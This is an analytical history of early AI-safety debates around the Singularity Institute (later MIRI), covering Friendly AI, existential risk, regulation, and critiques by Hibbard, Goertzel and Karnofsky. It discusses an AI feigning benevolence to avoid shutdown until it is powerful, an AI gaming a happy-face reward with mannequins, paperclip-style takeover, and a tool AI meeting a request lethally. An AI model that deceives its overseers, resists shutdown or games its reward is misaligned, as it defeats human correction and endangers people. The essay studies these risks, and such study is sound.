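The assumption about hidden thoughts makes it much harder to rely on shutting an AI down. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since it couldn't achieve its goals if people destroyed it. A safe AI and a dangerous one would then behave alike while people could still switch them off. Researchers can now look for hidden reasoning in real models, but in 2001 such reasoning was only a possibility to plan for.

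Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make fundamental errors, but he thought they must make none that were beyond recovery. That is possible only if the AI helps to correct their errors, and the institute aimed to design an AI that would do so.

The danger from a hostile AI depends partly on how many AIs there are. If each of a million AIs independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 63 per cent. The same calculation applies to a single AI that makes a million changes to its own code, if each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster.

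But AIs with the same design would probably share its flaws, so their chances of being hostile would not be independent. A hostile AI would also have to get past all the others, which might be able to stop it if it had no head start. The assumption is more convincing if attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be with some weapons. Yudkowsky expected a different future, in which a single AI pulls far ahead of everything else, but a list of things to design for can include scenarios that wouldn't happen together.

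All this caution makes the problem harder, and Yudkowsky admitted that designers could make their assumptions so conservative that it became impossible. For example, they could assume that an AI would be so stupid when it began improving itself that nothing its programmers taught it would last. He still thought that extra safety might add less difficulty than people expected. He wanted Friendliness to survive programming errors, and even radiation that corrupted the AI's memory, because anything more fragile would probably not survive changes to the AI's whole way of thinking.

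The comparison with a bridge is weakest on the cost of a safety margin. Engineers know how much trucks weigh and how strong steel is, so they can work out what a tenfold margin will cost. Nobody could do that for Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate.

### A 0.1 per cent chance

Yudkowsky also used a calculation to argue for planning around the more powerful AI. An AI that controls a city's traffic is responsible for a few million people, while an AI with its own nanotechnology could affect everyone on Earth, about 6 billion people at the time. A 0.1 per cent chance of affecting 6 billion people gives the same expected number as the certainty of affecting 6 million (0.001 × 6 billion). He said he didn't follow such arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that planners should consider the stakes of each scenario as well as its probability.

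The calculation leaves out how much good the planning would do. If careful work could prevent every traffic disaster but only one in a hundred of the disasters that a superintelligence might cause, working on the traffic controller would do a hundred times as much good. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks. An AI that stayed Friendly when it had nanotechnology would probably be safe in charge of traffic too. But this helps only if somebody manages to build such an AI.

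A more serious objection is that when the stakes are vast, even a tiny probability can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of affecting 6 billion people counts as only 6,000 people, so the traffic controller wins easily. But if we include 6 trillion possible future people, the same chance counts as 6 million again. Anyone can win this kind of argument by imagining a bigger future, without any more evidence.

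Yudkowsky later named the problem "Pascal's mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The objection is especially relevant to later arguments about the whole human future. Bostrom (2011) wrote in *The concept of existential risk* that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

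In 2001 Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely scenario, so his argument did not depend on a tiny probability. If he was right, people had good reason to prepare for one even without counting future generations. This answers the objection, but only by relying on a forecast that he had not supported well. Someone who thought the chance was only 5 per cent could still agree that preparing made sense, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks. At one in a billion, the objection seems right to me, and it is hard to say where between the two the argument stops being sensible.

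### What Bostrom added

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* counted the danger from AI among the *existential risks*, those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom developed the paper from a talk at a Foresight gathering, as he explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*.

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local and terminal, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. People have learned to deal with car accidents and epidemics through trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. He also expected markets to do too little about these risks, because everybody benefits from reducing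 them, whether or not they helped pay for it.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions.
- **Crunches** leave some humans alive but permanently stop them from developing into something greater.
- **Shrieks** lead to an advanced future that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are futures in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

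He tentatively ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" as the fourth most probable bang, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. Its makers have mistaken a subgoal, which the AI should want only as a means to something else, for a supergoal, which it wants for its own sake. *Creating Friendly AI* contains almost the same example, with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem.

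A flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, so a failure could be final without killing anyone. A small group might control the first superintelligence and use it to impose their own values on the world permanently, even though the machine was doing exactly what its makers wanted.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. The young Yudkowsky had concluded from a similar idea that it would behave well. Bostrom pointed out that its designers would choose its initial motives. He thought they should give it the supergoal of philanthropy, but warned that they might not, either because they wanted it to serve only themselves or because they made a mistake.

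His example of a mistake was a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, quotes him as saying it would turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Making paperclips doesn't sound dangerous, but the AI wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, because they live on a planet it could use for factories.

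### Imagining AIs as people

Yudkowsky wanted to explain why intelligent people kept getting this wrong. In a draft from August, he wrote that the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky, 2006). He knew of no major works on AI as a global risk that he could cite. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the finished chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

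People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because humans are so alike, which Yudkowsky explained with genetics. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and each gene is present in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so the organ hardly ever works and natural selection can't do much to improve it. Complex organs can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everybody has. People vary in the details, but they share the same basic emotions. AIs don't have a common ancestry, and Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

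Yudkowsky thought people were mistaken when they argued that an AI would eventually see the appeal of human values. He compared their mistake to the one behind old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and forgot to ask whether an insect would. The artist might reply that an advanced insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

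People do this even when they know better. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested people who firmly believed that God could be in several places and do several things at once. When they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole Earth. This group made the same mistake, though significantly less often.

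Yudkowsky also warned against what he called the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because it might not want to bake any. People commit the same fallacy when they argue that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe us out, or that we should build it because it could cure diseases. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he advised people not to claim that all possible minds would do something, or that none would.

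This is a strong argument against assuming that an AI will be kind because we would be kind in its place, but it is much weaker as evidence that an AI will be dangerous. Engineers don't choose at random from all possible minds, and an AI that learned from human writing might be much more like us than most of those minds would be. It might also only sound like us, so its builders would still need to find out what it wanted.

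### Why testing might not be enough

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to fail at building a Friendly AI. A *philosophical failure* is building the wrong thing. His example was programmers who make an AI establish communism, or whatever political system they favour, because they believe it will make people happy. If they are mistaken, the AI will carry on anyway, because they gave it a fixed method instead of the goal the method was meant to achieve. A *technical failure* is building something that doesn't work as its makers think it does.

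He illustrated technical failure with a story that he admitted might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it correctly sorted a hundred new pictures set aside for testing. The army then found that it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs were all from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

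Programmers could correct an AI and try again only while it was less powerful than they were. Its situation would change most when it surpassed them, so its goals might work in every test they could set and then go wrong once it had options that no test had included. Yudkowsky therefore thought that programmers couldn't rely on watching the AI, rewriting it against its will or controlling its rewards. They needed an AI that didn't want to harm people in the first place.

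Yudkowsky's best answer to Legg's objection that safety work needs a concrete design depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly, there should be many small accidents to learn from, and each new system will differ only a little from the last. If it improves very quickly, the most important change may come all at once. Yudkowsky planned for the second case, but he accepted that a plan should not leave people worse off if an AI stayed near the human level for years.

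## Why did the institute reject regulation, and what did Bill Hibbard answer?

In the final chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that governments would probably make things worse by stepping in, even if one failure with a superintelligence could be final. He gave a minus sign to regulation and to "relinquishment", which means agreeing never to develop a technology. He gave a plus only to "selective support", which means choosing the projects one trusts and helping them go faster.

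### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for relinquishment in April 2000 in a *Wired* magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so that a single accident could spread. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. A news report on the essay, carried by the farm and trade policy group IATP, quotes Joy as wanting to limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

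Other futurists objected at once. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. A founder of the Extropy Institute, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic".

Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He thought humanity had never been united enough to relinquish anything, and he suggested trying relinquishment first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. If the democracies banned AI, he argued, computers would keep getting cheaper, and the technology would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

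Joy's precedent rather supports Yudkowsky, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept a large programme. But even a ban that eventually fails can delay a technology, so Yudkowsky also needed to show that delay was harmful. He argued that faster computers reduce how clever researchers need to be to build an AI, but don't make it any easier to work out how to make one Friendly. In 2001 he thought building an AI was still the harder problem, but that it would eventually become the easier one, and people would then be able to build AIs they could not make safe. If governments slowed AI research but not chip development, the first AI would be more likely to arrive after that point.

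This is a good argument against slowing AI research alone, but it is less convincing against slowing chip development too. Even if the safety problem never gets easier, people are more likely to solve it if they have more years to work on it.

Yudkowsky used invented figures to show how fear could lead people to the wrong policy. Suppose a ban has a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger, and that if it fails, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. Careful development with a definite 20 per cent risk is far safer, but it sounds worse to somebody who finds every such risk intolerable. With these figures, a ban would need about a 78 per cent chance of success to be the better choice. But the result depends heavily on how safe the alternative is. If careful development had an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a ban with a 12 per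 cent chance of success would be better.

### Rules that look safe

Yudkowsky expected regulators to choose rules that sounded reassuring. Every proposal he had heard would have made some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or impossible to remove, in the style of Asimov's Laws. In his own design, programmers would explain to the AI why they had given it its goals, so that it could correct mistakes in them. He expected politicians to see that ability as a loophole.

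He granted that a review board could do some good without being cleverer than the best researchers, if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust "the selection process whereby the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects".

He also doubted that anybody could enforce a good rule. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for encryption fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about the reasons they give an AI for its goals. Yudkowsky compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who didn't understand the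 idea would write code that only looked well organised.

The enforcement argument is the better of the two, at least against laws about how an AI should think. It is weaker against laws about who may build a very powerful system or how much computing power they may use. The argument about the smartest researchers is weak because a project can lead by having more money, as Yudkowsky acknowledged elsewhere in the chapter, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at making it safe. By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had decided that he wasn't ready to build an AI himself.

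Yudkowsky distrusted government before he made these arguments. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Principle of Nonsuppression*, he warned that people who campaigned for a law against nanotechnology would get one regulating every advanced technology. His signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". In April 2001, he told a journalist by email that there was "a good chance" the government would interfere and spoil the singularity (*More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*).

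The institute therefore offered advice. In June 2001, it published its "Guidelines on Friendly AI" alongside *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky hoped they would do for AI what the Foresight guidelines did for nanotechnology. The institute's guidelines recommended features that other projects might soon need if their AIs were to become Friendly later. The fifth recommendation, for example, was that an AI should model the process that had created it and judge which parts of that process were valid, so that it could discount a programmer's prejudice if it found one among its goals. The institute had no way to make anyone follow the guidelines.

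### Who would set the values?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines, thought this was a fundamental error. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), sent to the SL4 list and a second list for AI researchers on 9 May 2003, argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers. The corporations and governments that owned those computers, rather than individual researchers, would decide what the AIs valued. Corporations would build AIs to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through a regulator that monitored AI development.

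Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a general who ordered an AI to win wars would fail to control it, because nobody who thought in those terms would understand the subject well enough to make an AI do what they meant. He said people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". A team that did know how to give an AI any values could choose ones that fairly represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that people with such deep understanding would do anything "so small and mean".

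The point about accidents is important, and Hibbard's critique had neglected it. A company that wants only profit still has to get an AI to pursue profit, and may fail disastrously. But Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that there was "nothing to fight over". He assumed that anyone skilled enough to control a superintelligence would also be generous. This is a strange assumption for him, since he thought a machine could be intelligent without having good values. Bostrom had already described how a small group could use a perfectly working AI to impose its values on the world. Hibbard was also right about who would own the machines, since a few very large companies now build most of the leading AI systems.

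Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 11 May that officials regulate nuclear power, which is also complicated and dangerous. He admitted that regulation might fail, but thought unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without it. Neither man gave much evidence for his confidence.

Later that month the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. Hibbard wrote at length to Yudkowsky and the rest of SL4 that he expected years or even decades to pass between the first truly intelligent machines and the singularity. He thought an AI would have to learn judgement from experience, as people do. The public would see the machines coming, become frightened and demand action, and the American government might set up a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He conceded that regulation would be too late if the change came too quickly for governments to react. He also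 thought that regulating the AI research of 2003 would be counter-productive. His plan therefore gave no protection against a sudden takeoff from an obscure project, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

### Missing definitions

Hibbard's second criticism was that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Wealthy organisations could define these words to suit themselves and still claim to follow the guidelines. He made a similar complaint about *Creating Friendly AI*, whose definition of Friendliness depends on what most people's minds have in common. Only a superintelligence could work that out, so the programmers would have to choose the values that guided the AI until then.

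Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and called it "alarming" that he lacked the whole specification, but he denied that a better definition would restrain anybody. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. He also didn't think a young AI should act in the real world at all. Hibbard pointed out that it would need access to many people to learn what they had in common.

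Hibbard was right that regulators can't use an undefined standard. Although Yudkowsky was right that his guidelines were meant for people who wanted to cooperate, even they would need to know what "valid" meant. In *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard later accepted that Yudkowsky had removed these undefined words in a new theory, coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004. Under that theory, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Hibbard complained that the theory still ignored politics.

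### Beliefs and rewards

Hibbard's last criticism was of the institute's model of intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI* treats a mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to its beliefs and updates them by a mathematical rule as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought intelligence depended fundamentally on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and learns which actions bring rewards. Such a system has to work out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward, and he believed that reasoning had evolved to solve this problem. He argued that because the institute had left learning out of its account of intelligence, it had to put ordinary parts of intelligence into its account of safety. In his view, the fifth recommendation gave designers no guidance on safety, because any intelligent machine would model the events that created it.

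Yudkowsky replied that "non-Bayesian reasoning" seemed mathematically impossible and that reinforcement emerged from Bayesian reasoning. But Hibbard had said only that Bayesian reasoning was not enough, which is true in at least one respect, because a rule for revising beliefs doesn't determine what a mind will want. He was also right to expect reinforcement learning to matter, and companies now use it to train their leading AI systems. His remark about the fifth recommendation is less persuasive, because an AI might understand where its goals came from and see no reason to change them.

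### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said none of them had yet managed to. Three days later Hibbard proposed that any machine that learned, and could carry out more than about 10^15 operations a second, must have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

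Hibbard proposed a strict version of regulation, in which only a government project could build superintelligent machines, and a milder one, which licensed other projects and put inspectors in their design teams. Chip factories are few and hard to hide, so governments could require powerful chips to stop working if somebody linked too many of them without a certificate, or could restrict the chips to inspected computer centres. Police could look for informers among the experts that an illegal project would need. Treaties would ban military use, and an international agency would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that surprises, such as Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations, could upset the plan.

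Yudkowsky criticized the reward and ignored the inspectors. He argued that an AI rewarded for seeing happy faces could meet its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work perfectly, he said, until it was powerful enough to replace the humans. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness comes from family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

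Yudkowsky won this part of the argument. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but his rule would make the AI care only about the sound. The AI might fully understand what makes people happy and still prefer mannequins because they would earn it more reward. In June 2006 Hibbard was still telling Yudkowsky that his particular examples didn't demonstrate a general problem. But the same problem can arise whenever a machine is rewarded for a measurable sign of something and finds an easier way to produce the sign.

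This objection doesn't rule out the enforcement plan, since governments could use the same inspectors and chip controls to enforce a better rule. Governments would have had to revise the fixed threshold regularly, because a single leading AI chip can now carry out about 10^15 simple operations a second.

Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that elections could settle the matter. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote, and he argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. In May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute, which hoped to build a superintelligence, meant to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he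 wanted to know who would enforce its design.

### The institute changes its mind

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought that the benefits of AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce, although they wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of Yudkowsky's colleagues said that the institute needed to make technical progress "since no one else will".

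The institute changed course in 2023. The following January, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff had become more pessimistic that anybody would learn to make AI safe in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut such development down worldwide. Replying to a post by Roko, an employee said the institute now had a Technical Governance Team and did much less research on making AI safe. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend advanced AI research.

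In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt.

The two reasons in the newsletter correspond to the two main quantities in Yudkowsky's 2001 calculation. He had assumed that careful development was fairly safe and that a ban would almost certainly fail. Once he thought careful development was likely to end in disaster, even a ban that was unlikely to succeed became worth attempting.

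He still disagreed with Hibbard's view that officials could supervise the building of a safe superintelligence, and he still expected the catastrophe to come from people who didn't understand what they were building, whatever their intentions. A halt avoids his old objection to regulation, because inspectors only have to find out whether somebody is building an AI, not judge whether its goals are good. Supporting a halt puts the institute closer to Joy, though it wants the halt to last until the world finds a safer way forward. Enforcing one would probably require the chip controls, inspectors and treaties that Hibbard proposed in 2003.

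Yudkowsky's objections to Joy now apply to his own proposed halt. Some countries might refuse to join, and better chips and methods could eventually let a small group build what now takes an enormous data centre. Inspectors can find data centres, so a halt looks more practical than it did in 2001. But a halt lasting decades would also have to restrict research that could make those data centres unnecessary.

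## How did outsiders judge the institute before it changed its name?

Few other people read the mailing lists where Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued. Between 2005 and 2012 the institute gained a rich backer, a yearly conference and a popular website, and many more people began to ask whether it deserved support. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky published long answers. Both took the dangers of AI seriously but thought the institute had argued its case badly.

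### Money, a conference and a blog

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, a few days before the end of his first matching challenge, which raised $200,000, half of it from him. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia-style history, the institute planned to spend the money on more staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford University. In a note printed in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Tyler Emerson, the executive director, said that Yudkowsky's work had especially impressed Thiel. According to the same blog's *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, in 2007 Thiel funded a second challenge, for $400,000, and Kurzweil joined the board of directors.

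The Stanford conference, on 13 May 2006, was the first Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke. The institute later described the Summit as its own creation, with Kurzweil and Thiel as co-founders, but Emerson said at the time that a Stanford programme had organised it and that the institute was one of three co-sponsors. A Summit followed every year until 2012, in New York or the Bay Area. Attendance was usually over 800, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The speakers in 2010 included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind that year.

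The institute invited many speakers who disagreed with it, so a full hall suggested interest in the singularity but not necessarily agreement about the danger. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with no particular topic, and the moderator began by asking when they had realised they wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky answered that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world", according to The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society.

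LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the two debated takeoff on it in 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong as a community blog on the same subjects, and by April he had finished the long series of essays that readers call the Sequences. In 2003 he had planned a book on rationality to attract talented people to the institute, and the essays served much the same purpose. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, many of the visiting fellows whom the institute began inviting in 2009 had first come across it on LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter story about a rationalist Harry, through which at least four major donors later learned of the institute.

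### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel became the institute's director of research in September 2007, although he was trying to build the kind of machine that Yudkowsky thought nobody was ready to build. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to create general AI. Yudkowsky, the institute's chief researcher, had decided more than five years earlier that the theory of safety had to come first.

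Goertzel later wrote that he had never directed any of the institute's research apart from OpenCog. Support for the project shrank in 2009, when Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. Goertzel eventually gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser.

In autumn 2010 he described his current AI project on his blog, and people influenced by the institute filled the comments. Several hoped he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, answered them. The Scary Idea is that working towards advanced AI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this anywhere. He therefore put one together himself,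 in the post that IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, republished:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
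4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.
5. So anyone who builds an advanced AI without such a design will probably end the human race.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the other premises. He thought human values were robust because they had kept changing throughout history and already took many forms. He expected gradual progress until an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and a hard takeoff only after that. He had no strong opinion on whether an apparently friendly AI would stay friendly during a takeoff, and thought people would have to find out from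 experiments.

Goertzel mainly complained that the institute had shown only that a disaster was possible and then treated it as likely. But his argument still allowed for considerable danger. If, for example, a hard takeoff had a 30 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of going badly, the risk of disaster would be 15 per cent. That is well short of "highly likely" but far more than anyone would accept from a power station. His case for going ahead therefore rested on the benefits. He thought advanced AI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, and he joked that people who held it back were killing his grandmother.

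He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a program applies to a real machine only if the assumptions about physics are right, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a mathematical goal. He had sketched a design that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. People could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race. This plan assumes early machines are a reasonable guide to later ones, and Yudkowsky had argued that they might not be.

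Readers on LessWrong debated whether a superintelligence would have selfish reasons to keep humans around. One reader cited the economic principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything might still profit from trading with them. Others replied that the principle assumes the stronger partner can't turn the weaker one into something more useful, whereas a superintelligence could perhaps take people apart and build better workers from the material. The reply is correct, so trade would protect people only while replacing them was difficult or expensive.

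Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was mostly fair. Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* contained many parts of the argument, and hundreds of blog posts contained others, but readers had to guess how likely each step was. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that humanity was already on a risky course. Goertzel accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. They still disagreed about how likely this was, and whether theory or experiment would do more to prevent it.

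In 2010, Goertzel wrote that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil didn't accept the Scary Idea either. Bostrom later argued in his book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could pose a major existential risk. Goertzel responded to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a paper also titled *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015).

### Karnofsky declines to recommend it

GiveWell, which Karnofsky helped found, looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. GiveWell (2010) said on its blog that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky gave his reasons in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

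Karnofsky doubted that a theory of Friendliness would help much. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed an AI to maximise a Friendly goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent if somebody switched it on, because he thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof or their definition of security was wrong. He also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. He had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed.

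Karnofsky's most original objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought most software already worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the Friendliness problem before they built any agents. He argued that the institute, by concentrating on agents, was probably making a catastrophe slightly more likely, if it had any effect at all.

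Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil, its best-known supporters, disagreed with its main claims. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had not tested this by attempting anything whose success outsiders could recognise. They spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget, which Karnofsky considered a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

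He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. He still thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, and suggested that donors put their money into a fund for it until a better organisation came along. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

### What the institute conceded

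Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He read Karnofsky's draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky printed this response at the top of his post and counted it in the institute's favour.

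Muehlhauser later said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about how to run an organisation. He defended the time spent on blogs and conferences as a way to find supporters. The institute needed them, he argued, before it could get the money and people for a Friendly AI team, which would require at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians.

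In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to an organisation without audited accounts. Muehlhauser admitted that the accounts were not yet in good enough order for an audit and said he was hiring a bookkeeper. Another representative said the board knew donors would hold the theft against the institute but reported it anyway, partly because thieves who go unreported often move on to another charity. Reporting the theft speaks well of the board's honesty, but the state of the accounts supported Karnofsky's doubts about its competence.

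### What Yudkowsky disputed

Yudkowsky answered only the part about tools. He thought a tool far cleverer than people would not be as simple as Google Maps, because it couldn't check every possible plan. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that gave better advice than that would have to do original research and write its own new programs.

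People might also be unable to check the advice. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users would have to trust its prediction of what the resulting protein would do. Programmers could require plans that people understood, but they would have to define "understand" precisely, and a bad definition could be dangerous. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts with great confidence that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself in despair, which meets his request because it ends the disease at no cost.

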